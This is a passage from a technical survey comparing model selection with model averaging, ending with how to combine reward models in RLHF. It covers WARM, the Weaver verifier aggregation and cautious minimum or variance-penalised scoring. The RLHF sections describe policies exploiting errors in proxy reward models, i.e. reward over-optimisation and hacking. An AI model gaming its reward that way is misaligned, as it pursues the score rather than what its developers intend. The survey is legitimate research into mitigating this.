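Yuan and Yang (2005), in *Combining linear regression models*, proposed a way to quantify instability, which Breiman's definition does not do. They perturb the sample, run the selection again and measure how far the estimate moves, and they call the result perturbation instability in estimation, or PIE. In their comparisons, combining models gave better estimates than selection when instability was high, and they offer a rule of thumb for choosing between the two based on PIE. Among the combining methods, one that sets weights by splitting the sample usually did better than a form of Bayesian averaging.

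A developer can apply Yuan and Yang's idea to reward models without retraining them. The developer can resample the held-out prompts a few hundred times, select a winner each time, and record how often the winner changes and how many best-of-16 picks change with it. This measures only the instability that comes from the held-out sample. Measuring the instability that comes from training the candidates requires retraining them with new seeds or new preference data.

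### Why returning a single candidate can be slow

Selection has a more basic limitation that no better criterion can remove, and it appears even with only two candidates. Suppose we are estimating the mean of some outcomes that have a standard deviation of 1. Candidate A always predicts 1, candidate B always predicts −1, and the true mean is 0.1. A's squared error is 0.81 and B's is 1.21. With 100 observations, selection picks B about 16% of the time, so its average squared error is 0.06 higher than A's.

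With 10,000 observations and a true mean of 0.01, the choice is exactly as hard as before, and selection again picks B 16% of the time. The average shortfall is 0.006, so a hundred times as much data has reduced it only to a tenth of its earlier value. An equal average of the candidates predicts 0. Its squared error is 0.01 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second, far below that of either candidate.

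Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by mirror averaging*, prove a general version. If a rule must return one of M candidates after seeing n observations, its worst-case shortfall relative to the best candidate shrinks no faster than √(log M / n), even for squared error. A suitable average can achieve log M / n. With five candidates and 1,000 observations, these rates are about 0.04 and 0.0016, ignoring constants.

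Their average starts from equal weights and goes through the observations one at a time, moving weight towards the candidates with the lowest loss so far. The final weights are the average of the weights from all the steps. The benchmark for this method is the best single candidate, whereas JMA's is the best mixture, which is harder to match.

The theorem on selection covers the worst case, where the candidates are as hard to tell apart as the sample size allows. If the gap between two candidates is fixed, the chance of picking the wrong one falls exponentially with more data, and selection has no lasting disadvantage. Selection does badly when candidates are nearly tied but make different predictions, so the theorem is compatible with the practical case for selection.

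### Where the gain comes from in nested regressions

For nested regressions, we can calculate exactly how much the best average improves on the best single model. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, take the inputs in a fixed order, so the first candidate uses only the first input, the second uses the first two, and so on. They rewrite the inputs as uncorrelated components, so each candidate has one more component than the previous candidate. They assume the errors are independent and have the same variance σ².

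Let t be the squared size of a component's true contribution, and let s = σ²/n be the noise level, the error from estimating one component with n observations. Leaving a component out adds t to the total error, and including it adds s. If the components are ordered from largest to smallest, the best single model includes those with t above s and leaves out the rest, so each component adds min(t, s).

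An average can include a component in part. If the candidates that contain it have a total weight of g, the average keeps a fraction g of its estimated contribution, at a cost of

(1 − g)²t + g²s.

The first term is the error from shrinking the true contribution, and the second is the remaining noise. The best g is t/(t + s), which gives a total error of ts/(t + s). This is lower than the error from selection by min(t, s)²/(t + s). The table gives the total errors in units of s.

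| Size of component, t | Cost with the best single model | Cost with the best average | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 1% |

The saving is largest, at one half, when t equals s. The best single model includes strong components and leaves out weak ones, and an average does nearly the same. Averaging helps with components that are barely distinguishable from noise in the data, because it can include them partially.

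Peng (2023), in *Model averaging*, explains this as a form of shrinkage. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that shrinking several noisy estimates towards zero can reduce their total error. Peng shows that Mallows averaging of nested models minimises the same estimate of error as a set of Stein estimators, with a tighter constraint on the weights. For nested models, a single model with well-chosen shrinkage can therefore provide much of the benefit of averaging.

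Whether the total gain is large depends on how much of the error comes from components near the noise level. For a constant c above 1, Cui and Yang add up the costs of all components whose t lies between s/c and cs, and divide by the total error of the best single model. They leave the first component out of the sum, because every candidate includes it. Their theorem has two parts:

- As n grows, the relative gain from averaging stays above some positive level if and only if this share does so for some fixed c.
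- The gain tends to zero if and only if the share tends to zero for every fixed c.

In their examples, some components are much stronger than the noise, some are exactly at the noise level and many are much weaker. In the limit, the relative gain is

½ × (number at the noise level) / (number of strong ones + number at the noise level + total size of the weak ones, in units of s).

In one example with n observations, √n components are at the noise level, about n^(3/4) are weak and far fewer are strong. The gain from averaging tends to 1/2 if the weak components are tiny even when added together, and to 1/4 if their total size equals the number of components at the noise level. If their total size is much larger, the gain tends to 0, even though the number of components at the noise level keeps growing. The gain also tends to 0 when every component is weak, however many there are, because the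 best average and the best single model both leave out nearly everything.

These results include earlier ones by Peng and Yang, who showed in 2022 that averaging keeps a substantial advantage when the coefficients decay slowly, but that the advantage vanishes when they decay fast. The formulas above show why. If the jth coefficient is 1/j, the number of components near the noise level grows with √n, and the relative gain tends to 1 − π/4, or about 21%. If it is e^(−j), only a few components are ever near the noise level while the number of strong ones keeps growing, so the relative gain tends to zero.

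Xu and Zhang (2022), in *From Model Selection to Model Averaging*, extend the comparison to correlated inputs, inputs that enter in groups, and errors that are related over time or differ in variance. They define each group's importance as roughly the bias it removes divided by the variance it adds, and find that whether averaging is substantially better than selection depends on how quickly importance decays.

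These results assume that the strongest components come first, which an analyst cannot know in advance. Cui and Yang show that the same formulas hold for any other order if neighbouring components are pooled into blocks and t is replaced by the block's average. In an extreme case with 24 components, the whole signal is in the last one and has size 23s. The best single model has an error of 24s, and the best average has nearly half as much, 12.5s. Putting that component first would reduce both errors to s. A large gain from averaging can therefore result from a badly built set of candidates.

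The gain can never exceed one half here, but that limit applies only to nested regressions. The candidates in the example with predictions of 1 and −1 were not nested, and averaging removed almost all the error because they erred in opposite directions. Separately trained reward models are not nested either, so the limit does not apply to them.

### Estimating the gain from data

The true sizes of the components are unknown, so Cui and Yang also estimate the gain from data. They minimise the criterion used in Mallows averaging over single models and over all averages, and take the relative difference between the two minima as the estimate. It converges to the true gain if extreme errors are rare and there are not too many components for the amount of data.

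They tested this on the prices of about 53,600 diamonds, using 24 nested models that predict the logarithm of price from weight, dimensions and quality. They fitted the models to samples of 500 to 25,000 diamonds, 500 times for each size. As the samples grew, the estimated gain fell steadily, and so did the actual advantage of Mallows averaging over selection, measured on diamonds held back for testing. Averaging had the lower mean error at every size, but the difference was negligible in the largest samples. This fits the theory, because when the list of candidates is fixed, more data lowers the noise level until few components are still close to it.

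For normally distributed errors, there is also a confidence interval for the gain that is valid at any sample size. It can be too wide to be of much use, and in one simulated setting it covered almost the whole possible range.

Averaging may gain little even when many candidates are equally good. Cui and Yang also give a case in which the number of exactly tied models grows without limit and the gain still tends to zero. If two models have the same mean squared error, their equal-weight average has that error minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between their predictions. Averaging tied models is therefore worthwhile only if their predictions differ by a large amount relative to their error.

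### Whether the weights are stable

If a small change in the data can change which model is selected, it might also change the averaging weights. Two numerical cases show when this matters. Both use the matrix of held-out squared errors and cross-products from which JMA sets its weights.

First, suppose candidates A and B make different mistakes, with a cross-product of 0.2, and A has an error of 1.00. If B's error is 0.95 in one held-out sample and 1.05 in another, selection switches from B to A, but the fitted weight on A rises only from 0.48 to 0.52.

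The weights are least stable when two candidates make nearly identical predictions, but a wrong weight then adds little error, at least on responses like those in the held-out data. For example, if the candidates have a cross-product of 1.00 and errors of 1.00 and 1.02, the best weight on the first is 1. If another sample gives the same cross-product but an error of 1.01 for both, the best weight is 0.5. A weight that is off by d adds d² times the mean squared difference between the candidates' predictions. That difference is 0.02 here, so a weight that is off by 0.5 adds only 0.005 to the error.

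This protection depends on the weights staying between zero and one. Without that limit, near-identical candidates can receive weights such as 30 and −29, which magnify any small difference between them thirtyfold. Zhu and Zou (2023), in *Stability and L2-penalty in Model Averaging*, observe that extreme weights tend to appear when candidates are highly correlated and the weights are unrestricted. They add λ times the sum of the squared weights to the JMA or Mallows criterion, as ridge regression does for coefficients. They prove that some positive λ always lowers the mean squared error of the weights relative to the best ones.

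To choose λ, they try 100 values, discard the half with the larger ten-fold cross-validation errors, and average the weights from the rest. When nested models were fitted to 110 people from the 1976 wage data that Hansen and Racine had used, the mean test error was 0.168 for JMA, 0.164 with the penalty, and 0.185 for selection by AIC. With 420 people, the errors were 0.148, 0.147 and 0.152. The penalised versions also did best in most of the simulations, but they did worse than most other methods when the inputs explained much of the outcome and the coefficients decayed slowly.

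Zhu and Zou also study stability formally, as the change in error when one observation is removed or replaced. They prove that the average effect of replacing one observation shrinks to zero if and only if the gap between the error on the training data and on new data does, and that both shrink at the same rate. Their penalised criteria are stable in this sense and approach the lowest possible error. However, the guarantee weakens quickly as candidates are added, since doubling their number multiplies the bound by about 11. The proof also assumes that no candidate is nearly a combination of the others, although the penalty is most needed when one is.

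A developer averaging reward models would do better to keep the weights non-negative and make them sum to one, as well as adding the penalty. Without these constraints, the penalty pulls all the weights towards zero, which shrinks the proxy reward and so acts like a stronger KL penalty. With a fixed sum, the penalty instead pulls the weights towards equality, and it gives duplicate models equal weight.

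### What carries over to reward models

The arithmetic of unstable selection applies directly to reward models, whatever their form, because it involves only counts of right and wrong answers. Comparisons that share a prompt carry less information than independent ones, which makes selection even less stable. The log loss of an average is never higher than the weighted average of the candidates' log losses, because the loss is convex, but it can be higher than the loss of the best candidate.

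The theorem about rules that return a single candidate comes closest to covering reward models. Juditsky and colleagues prove its positive half, which concerns averages, under general assumptions on the loss, not just for squared error. The log loss has the kind of curvature such results need if the gaps between scores are bounded. The candidates can be trained in any way, as long as they are fixed before the weighting data arrive. A developer who downloads five reward models and scores them on fresh, independent comparisons is in roughly this position.

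Cui and Yang's formulas apply to reward models only by analogy. The formulas assume linear regressions fitted by least squares and nested in a known order, and the extension to candidates that are not nested remains an open problem in their paper. Fine-tuned networks have no list of components that one model includes and another omits. Still, preference data plausibly give a strong signal of some qualities, such as whether an answer addresses the question, and a weak signal of others, such as whether a cited source exists. Candidates trained with different seeds might pick up different weak signals, and averaging the candidates would then give each signal partial weight. No one has proved this for reward models, and it could fail if all the candidates miss the same signals.

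All of these results, like the JMA theorem, concern data drawn the same way as the sample, so a smaller held-out loss for the average does not prove that the gold reward will peak later or higher.

A developer can estimate how much averaging improves held-out loss without relying on a theorem. They can use one set of prompts to select the best single model and fit the averaging weights, then evaluate that model and the average on the same comparisons from a second set. If the average has no measurable advantage on the second set, the single model is a reasonable choice by that measure because it takes less compute. If the average does better, the developer still has to weigh the advantage against several times the scoring compute, and train policies to check whether it survives optimisation.

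## The case for equal weights

The simplest average gives every candidate the same weight. A developer puts the scores on a common scale and takes their mean, so there are no weights to fit to noise. The argument for equal weights is that this mean captures most of the benefit of averaging. Much of the evidence comes from economic forecasting, where simple averages have competed with fitted weights for decades.

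### The forecast combination puzzle

In 1969, Bates and Granger proposed combining forecasts with weights calculated from the variances and covariances of their past errors. Estimated weights often do worse than equal ones in practice, although the best possible weights cannot in theory. Stock and Watson (2004) forecast output growth in seven developed countries and found that the simple average and other methods whose weights barely responded to the data were among the most accurate. They called this the "forecast combination puzzle".

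Estimation error is the best-studied explanation for why a simple average can beat estimated weights. Smith and Wallis (2009) showed that this can happen when the best weights are close to equal, because estimating them adds noise, as *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) explains. Elliott (2011) worked out how much the best weights could gain over equal ones. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, reports that the gain is often too small to make up for the estimation error.

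Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, add several other causes. Economies change, so weights that suited old data may not suit new data. Forecasters usually discard poor models before combining the rest, which leaves candidates of similar quality. Publication bias may also contribute, since researchers have little reason to draw attention to the simple average when it does badly.

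Most of these causes have a counterpart in reward modelling. Developers often shortlist reward models by benchmark score, which makes the remaining candidates more alike. Training also changes the policy's outputs, so weights that suited the held-out comparisons may not suit later responses. The effect of estimation error depends on the number of comparisons and how unequal the candidates are.

### What a wrong weight costs

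Suppose two candidates have uncorrelated errors with variances v₁ and v₂, and the first gets weight w. The average then has an error variance of

w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂.

With uncorrelated errors, the earlier formula for the best weight reduces to w = v₂/(v₁ + v₂), and a weight that is off by d adds d²(v₁ + v₂) to the variance of the weighted average's error. If both models have an error variance of 1, equal weights are best and give a variance of 0.50. A weight that is off by 0.1 raises this only to 0.52.

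If the variances are 1 and 4, equal weights give an error of 1.25, which is worse than using the first candidate alone. The best weights, 0.8 and 0.2, give 0.80. If those weights are off by 0.1, the error rises to 0.85, which is still far better than with equal weights.

The fitted weight is a regression coefficient, so its typical error is easy to work out. With n independent held-out observations and normally distributed errors, fitting adds roughly 1/n of the lowest achievable error. The table shows how many observations fitted weights need to outperform equal weights on average.

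| Error variances | Equal weights | Best weights | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Fitted weights never do better |
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.550 | 0.545 | About 120 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.600 | About 24 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.250 | 0.800 | A handful |

An economist with quarterly data has only 100 observations after 25 years, which helps explain why equal weights do well when the forecasts are of similar quality. A developer combining reward models may have thousands of held-out comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, each fitted weight adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss, so five weights fitted to 1,000 independent comparisons add about 0.0025. With that much data, estimation error is a weak argument against fitting. A better argument is that fitting may gain almost nothing, especially if the candidates differ only in their random seeds.

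The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell from data which weights are better. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated two forecasts for which the best weight on one was 0.25. They fitted the weight to half of the data and tested it against equal weights on the other half. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, the test detected the fitted weight's advantage less than half the time. Some of the studies behind the puzzle may therefore have missed real differences.

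Frazier and colleagues attribute this puzzle to the usual practice of fitting the forecasting models first and the weights afterwards. They recommend fitting both together to minimise the loss of the combined forecast, and report that this resolved the puzzle in an example with daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. For reward models, the equivalent would be to train all the candidates jointly on the loss of their average. They would then effectively be parts of one large reward model, and downloaded models could not be used as they are.

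### When equal weights do badly

Qian and colleagues dispute the common claim that the simple average is robust. It performs well when someone has already removed the poor candidates, but adding a poor or redundant one can change the result substantially.

In one of their examples, the outcome is a signal plus noise. One candidate uses the signal correctly, and the other ignores it and always predicts the average outcome. If the signal and the noise each have a variance of 1, then as the data grow, the squared error approaches 1 for the first candidate, 2 for the second and 1.25 for their plain mean. More data cannot close the gap between the mean and the first candidate, because the weights never change. The second candidate adds no information, so using the first alone is best.

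Qian and colleagues distinguish this situation, in which no mixture can beat the best candidate, from one in which the candidates make different mistakes and a mixture can beat them all. Aiming for the best mixture adds more error in the worst case than aiming for the best single candidate. With K candidates and T observations, the worst-case added error is proportional to K log(1 + T/K)/T for the mixture when T is above K², and to (log K)/T for the single candidate. For five candidates and 1,000 observations, the first figure is about 16 times the second, ignoring constants.

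They suggest treating the simple average as another candidate, so that the combining method can favour it when it does well. A developer could do the same by adding the average to the list of reward models under comparison. This requires no new scoring, since the average can be computed from the scores each candidate has already given the held-out responses.

### A theorem about averaging reward models

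Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a theorem about the plain mean of several reward models. It concerns the ideal solution of training with a KL penalty of size τ. They first bound how far the gold reward of a policy trained on a proxy r can be from that of a policy trained on the gold reward g itself:

difference ≤ (W/τ) × SD(g) × √(average of (r − g)²).

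The standard deviation and the average are taken over the starting model's responses. W limits how much optimisation can multiply the probability of any response. If all scores lie between −B and B, W is at most e^(2B/τ).

The theorem then takes r to be the plain mean of n candidates, under three assumptions:

- **Independence.** The candidates are independent draws from one distribution, such as separate runs of the same training procedure.
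- **No average error.** For every prompt and response, the mean score over that distribution equals the gold reward exactly.
- **Bounded scores.** Neither the candidates' scores nor the gold reward can be arbitrarily large.

Under these assumptions the candidates' errors cancel on average, so the mean squared error of the plain mean is 1/n of a single candidate's. Taking the square root gives the theorem's result that the expected difference in gold reward shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2). Averaging four candidates halves the bound for a single candidate, and averaging five reduces it to 45%.

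The second assumption is the strongest. In the decomposition r_k = g + s + e_k, it requires the shared error s to be zero, apart from a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this and leave systematic bias to future work. If s is not zero, their proof still holds with g + s as the target instead of g, so the policy approaches the one that training on g + s would produce.

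Reward models trained with different seeds can be independent draws even when they share the same preference data and base model. But their average depends on what that data and base model tend to produce, so it need not equal the gold reward.

An example in the paper shows how the data alone can cause a large error. Suppose raters compare answers that use web search only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. The Bradley-Terry loss then doesn't constrain the gap in reward between the two groups. A reward model can fit every comparison perfectly and still overrate all the search-based answers by any amount. Averaging corrects this only if the candidates' errors in this gap happen to cancel.

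The bound is also very loose when optimisation is strong. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the limit on W is about 7.4 when τ is 1 and about 485 million when τ is 0.1, although two policies' gold rewards cannot differ by more than 2. The theorem therefore gives a rate of improvement but no useful guarantee for five candidates under a weak KL penalty.

The theorem also doesn't compare equal weights with fitted ones. Its candidates all come from the same distribution, so there is no reason to favour any of them in advance. The paper's experiments don't test averaging either, but they show how far practical training can fall short of the ideal solution the theorem describes. On a safety task, the largest possible gain in the optimised score was 2.76. Best-of-n reached 2.72, but the best runs of two reinforcement learning algorithms reached only 2.08 and 2.12.

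### Averaging parameters instead of scores

Ramé and colleagues (2024) proposed weight averaged reward models (WARM), an alternative to averaging scores that needs less compute. WARM averages the parameters, or "weights", of several reward models to make a single model, which scores each response once.

If the candidates share everything except a final linear layer, averaging their parameters gives exactly the mean of their scores. If they also differ in earlier layers, the result generally isn't the mean, but it can be close if training has not moved the candidates far from a common starting point. Parameter averaging therefore suits candidates fine-tuned from one base model, and does not work for reward models with different architectures.

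Later work creates different candidates within a single training run. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) make eight copies of some layers of a fine-tuned language model. One copy is always active, and a router picks two, four or six of the other seven for each token. Fu and Xue train this model on preference data, then merge the copies into a model of the original size. The always-active copy keeps a fixed weight of 0.75, and the other seven divide the remaining 0.25 according to weights fitted to 1,000 preference pairs.

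These fitted weights probably stay close to equal. They start equal, and the fitting takes at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. With an optimiser such as Adam, which Fu and Xue used in other stages, the seven weights could differ from one another by only about 4%. The comparison therefore mainly tests how the copies are trained and merged, and provides little evidence about fitted weights.

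Fu and Xue used reinforcement learning to train policies against their merged model, WARM, and the plain mean of four reward models with different seeds. These reward models all had 1.1 billion parameters, and a 13-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. Policies trained against the merged models with four or six active copies generally reached higher gold rewards than those trained against the plain mean or WARM, but their gold reward also fell after its peak.

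The advantage over the plain mean was less clear when another language model compared the final answers. The policy from the six-copy version won 22.0% of comparisons, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The policy from the four-copy version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The merged model's practical advantage is speed, since it scored responses as quickly as a single reward model, while the four-model average took four times as long.

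The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the reward models were poor. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, the six-copy version was right only 57.6% of the time and the plain mean 55.0%. Second, the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share their mistakes and fail to penalise them.

### Fitted weights when the models are unequal

The strongest evidence against equal weights comes from Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. They combined 33 verifiers (reward models and language models prompted to judge whether an answer is correct) to pick a correct answer from many attempts at questions in mathematics, science and other academic subjects. Fitted weights beat the plain mean by up to 11.2 percentage points, and by 7.8 points on average for the supervised methods.

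Those weights were fitted to the correct labels for the same responses used in the test, so the gains show what good weights could achieve rather than what a developer could expect on new questions. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used labels for 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, logistic regression fitted to 1% of the labels chose a correct answer 70.5% of the time, compared with 78.0% for taking the first attempt.

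Their own method, Weaver, needs few labels because it estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often that verifier agrees with the others. It first converts every score into a yes-or-no vote and discards verifiers that vote the same way too often. It uses a few labelled questions to set the cut-offs for the votes and estimate the share of correct answers.

A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose half the answers are correct, each verifier is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, and the verifiers make their mistakes independently. If verifier i has accuracy aᵢ, then

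2 × P(i and j agree) − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1).

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The three equations then give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%. A majority vote would be right 87.6% of the time, less often than A alone. Weights based on these accuracies let A outvote B and C combined, which is the best rule here.

The calculation depends on independent mistakes. Two verifiers with the same bias agree more often, so they look more accurate than they are.

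With 100 attempts per question, Weaver picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. The reward model ranked highest on RewardBench did so 72.7% of the time, and the plain mean of the ten highest-ranked models did so 69.1% of the time. This comparison favours Weaver because it used all 33 verifiers. When both methods used the same verifiers, Weaver beat the plain mean by 2.4 to 10.1 points.

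Part of Weaver's success comes from how it prepares the votes. In one set of tests, dropping verifiers with extreme voting patterns raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. In another, replacing a fixed cut-off with one based on 1% of the labels raised accuracy from 79.0% to 84.5%. A developer who prefers equal weights could still gain from removing bad verifiers first.

The verifiers also differed from one another much more than candidates from one training pipeline typically do. In the 70-billion-parameter setting, their accuracies spanned 29 points on average, and their scores had an average correlation of only about 0.03. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, by contrast, were almost equally accurate. The arithmetic of wrong weights suggests that fitting the weights should help a lot with Weaver's verifiers and very little with reward models that differ only in their seeds.

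### Ten labels per task

In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared equal and fitted weights with very few labels. For each of 26 design tasks, such as arranging a dorm room or a book cover, they asked a language model to write 50 short programs that each checked whether a layout met the description. A person labelled about ten layouts per task, and the team compared four ways of combining the programs' outputs.

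The table shows average F1 scores, which balance the share of accepted layouts that are good against the share of good layouts that are accepted. A perfect score is 1. The last two columns are for language models that judged pictures of the layouts directly, without the programs.

| Method | Programs, rooms | Programs, posters | Judges, rooms | Judges, posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
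| Logistic regression on the labels | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Single best verifier on the labels | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Weaver | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

With the programs, Weaver had the best or joint best score on 18 of the 26 tasks. Logistic regression and picking a single winner were erratic. Each was the best method on a few tasks and the worst on eight or nine. Raising the number of labels to 50 did not reliably help them match Weaver.

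The majority vote was steadier on most tasks but failed badly on some posters. On one, it scored 0.06, while the single best program scored 0.95. The labelled examples contained few good layouts, so many of the programs were too strict, and the equal vote rejected good designs.

With language models as judges, the majority vote did better than Weaver in both columns. It also matched or beat Weaver when the judges received a written description of the layout instead of a picture. These judges were poor at spatial reasoning, and agreement between verifiers is useful only if most of them are better than chance and they don't make the same mistakes.

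Weaver's lead with the programs may come partly from filtering as well as weighting. Zhang and colleagues found that Weaver failed on these tasks with its standard filter, so they added one that used the labels to discard unreliable programs. They describe this filter as part of the Weaver procedure, so the majority vote may have included programs that Weaver discarded.

Both studies test how well a combination picks out good responses, which is relevant to best-of-n. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested up to 1,024 attempts per question and found that Weaver kept narrowing the gap to a perfect verifier. Zhang and colleagues also used Weaver's verdicts to guide repeated attempts at a layout. A human evaluator accepted 89.6% of the results produced with detailed feedback, compared with 23.4% of those produced without a verifier. They didn't repeat this with a majority vote, so it is unclear how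 much the weights contributed.

Neither study trained a policy against the combined score, and training could change which weights are best. In the earlier example of five candidates that each reward a different trick, equal weights cut every bonus to a fifth. Weights of 0.6 for one candidate and 0.1 for each of the others keep 60% of the first candidate's bonus, and a policy under strong optimisation will tend to find it. The first candidate might be accurate enough on held-out comparisons, where its trick rarely appears, to justify its larger weight and still be the easiest to exploit.

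## The case for cautious scoring

An equal average of five reward models still includes a fifth of any one model's overestimate. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both select for high scores, so they tend to find the responses that some model overestimates most. Supporters of cautious scoring therefore think the mean is the wrong score to optimise a policy against, and would lower a response's score when the models disagree about it.

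### The minimum and the penalised score

Worst-case scoring gives each response the lowest score that any candidate gives it:

worst-case score = min(r₁, …, r_K).

This overrates a response only if every candidate does. Uncertainty-weighted scoring starts from the mean and subtracts a multiple λ of the variance between the candidates' scores:

penalised score = mean − λ × variance.

Suppose five candidates score three responses, and λ is 0.5.

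| Response | Candidates' scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 10 | 2.80 | 1 | −3.68 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 1 | 2.60 | 1 | 2.28 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 |

A has the highest mean because of a single score of 10. C has the highest minimum, as the only response that no candidate scores below 2. B has the highest penalised score, and would for any λ between about 0.02 and 0.94. Whether A is really the worst choice depends on whether the fifth candidate's score is an error or reflects something the others failed to detect, which we can't tell from the scores alone.

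The mean needs only a common scale, but both rules also need a common zero for each prompt. The right λ also depends on the scale. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ must be halved to keep the same balance between them.

### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the penalised score are limits or approximations of one formula. For a positive constant c, it is

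cautious score = −c × log(average of e^(−r_k/c)).

The formula can be derived by imagining an opponent who shifts weight from high-scoring candidates to low-scoring ones. The opponent chooses the weights that minimise the weighted score plus a penalty, which is c times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights. When c is very large, the penalty keeps the weights almost equal, and the result approaches the mean. As c approaches zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus variance/(2c), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to c = 1.

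With c = 1, the opponent raises the weight of the one candidate that gives B a low score from 20% to 65%, and B's score is 2.18. B still wins, but A now gets 1.22, whereas its penalised score was −3.68, far below the lowest score any candidate gave it. The variance counts an unusually high score as heavily as an unusually low one, so a single very high score can greatly reduce a response's penalised score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the candidates could justify a score below the minimum.

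They still recommend the variance version as a default for small ensembles, because finer features of the distribution are hard to estimate from a few candidates. Even the variance estimate is imprecise. With five candidates and normally distributed scores, its standard error is about 71% of the true variance, and reducing that to 20% would take 51 candidates.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting c equal to τ, the KL penalty coefficient, so that λ needs no tuning, though they note that c and τ need not be equal. With τ = 0.01, this would make λ equal to 50, a hundred times the main value in the experiment described below.

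Their paper also includes an argument against caution. Without an opponent, a Bayesian derivation gives the mirror image of the formula, c × log(average of e^(r_k/c)), which raises the scores of disputed responses. The case for caution therefore depends on expecting optimisation to favour overestimated responses, since uncertainty alone is no reason to mark a response down.

### The founding experiment

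*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* was the first study to test these rules on language models. It used Gao and colleagues' proxy and gold design with open models, including a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, supplied the gold reward and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The team ran the experiments with these labels and again with a random 25% of them reversed, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

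The reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble combined five models of the same size, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The team compared the results of using the ensemble's mean, minimum or penalised score with the average result of using each of the five models alone.

The best-of-n experiments used n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 8.4. With correct labels, all three rules raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model, and none over-optimised. With 25% label noise, the gain was about 75%, but the mean over-optimised while the cautious rules did not.

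Using the mean did little damage, though. With the 44-million-parameter candidates and noisy labels, the mean's final answers beat those chosen by single reward models 57.8% of the time, according to the gold model. The rate was 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the penalised score.

Cautious scoring made more difference in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and the smallest candidates, the policy trained on the penalised score won 59.0% of comparisons against policies trained on single reward models, compared with 50.8% for the policy trained on the mean. With the largest candidates, the win rates were 63.1% and 56.2% respectively.

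Cautious scoring needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to remove over-optimisation from reinforcement learning. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. With noisy labels, the mean did best with a coefficient of 0.1.

The team also tracked the variance between the candidates' scores during training. In the noisy runs, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the penalty. This supports the explanation that a policy trained on the mean drifts towards responses that the candidates score differently.

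Among the five 44-million-parameter candidates trained on correct labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. A developer selecting by held-out loss, as in cross-validation, would have rejected the most robust candidate. Five candidates with small differences in loss are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that lower validation loss does not guarantee less over-optimisation.

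For the main reinforcement learning comparison, the team chose the KL penalty that gave each method the best final gold reward. This makes the results look better than they should, because a developer cannot observe that reward and so could not choose the penalty this way. The answers were also of modest quality. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeated itself at length. The policies trained on the minimum and the penalised score wrote more varied answers but said the airport was 43 and 70 miles away, when it is about 14 miles from the city centre.

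### Cheaper and newer ensembles

An ensemble of five reward models takes up a lot of memory. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one network three final layers, each producing its own score, and used the lowest score. In reinforcement learning with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, this did about as well as using the lowest score from three full reward models, and it needed less memory and time.

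A more recent method takes the minimum over policies and trains no reward model. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues divide the preference data into separate subsets and train one policy directly on each. The final policy gives each response the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two policies give three possible responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The lowest values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the response on which the policies agree becomes the most likely. (The full method also corrects for differences between the policies' constants on each prompt.)

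Nobody can compute these probabilities for every possible text, so the method draws a response from one policy. It accepts the response with probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives it, divided by the probability from the policy that produced it. In the example, this takes two attempts on average, and it takes more when the policies disagree more.

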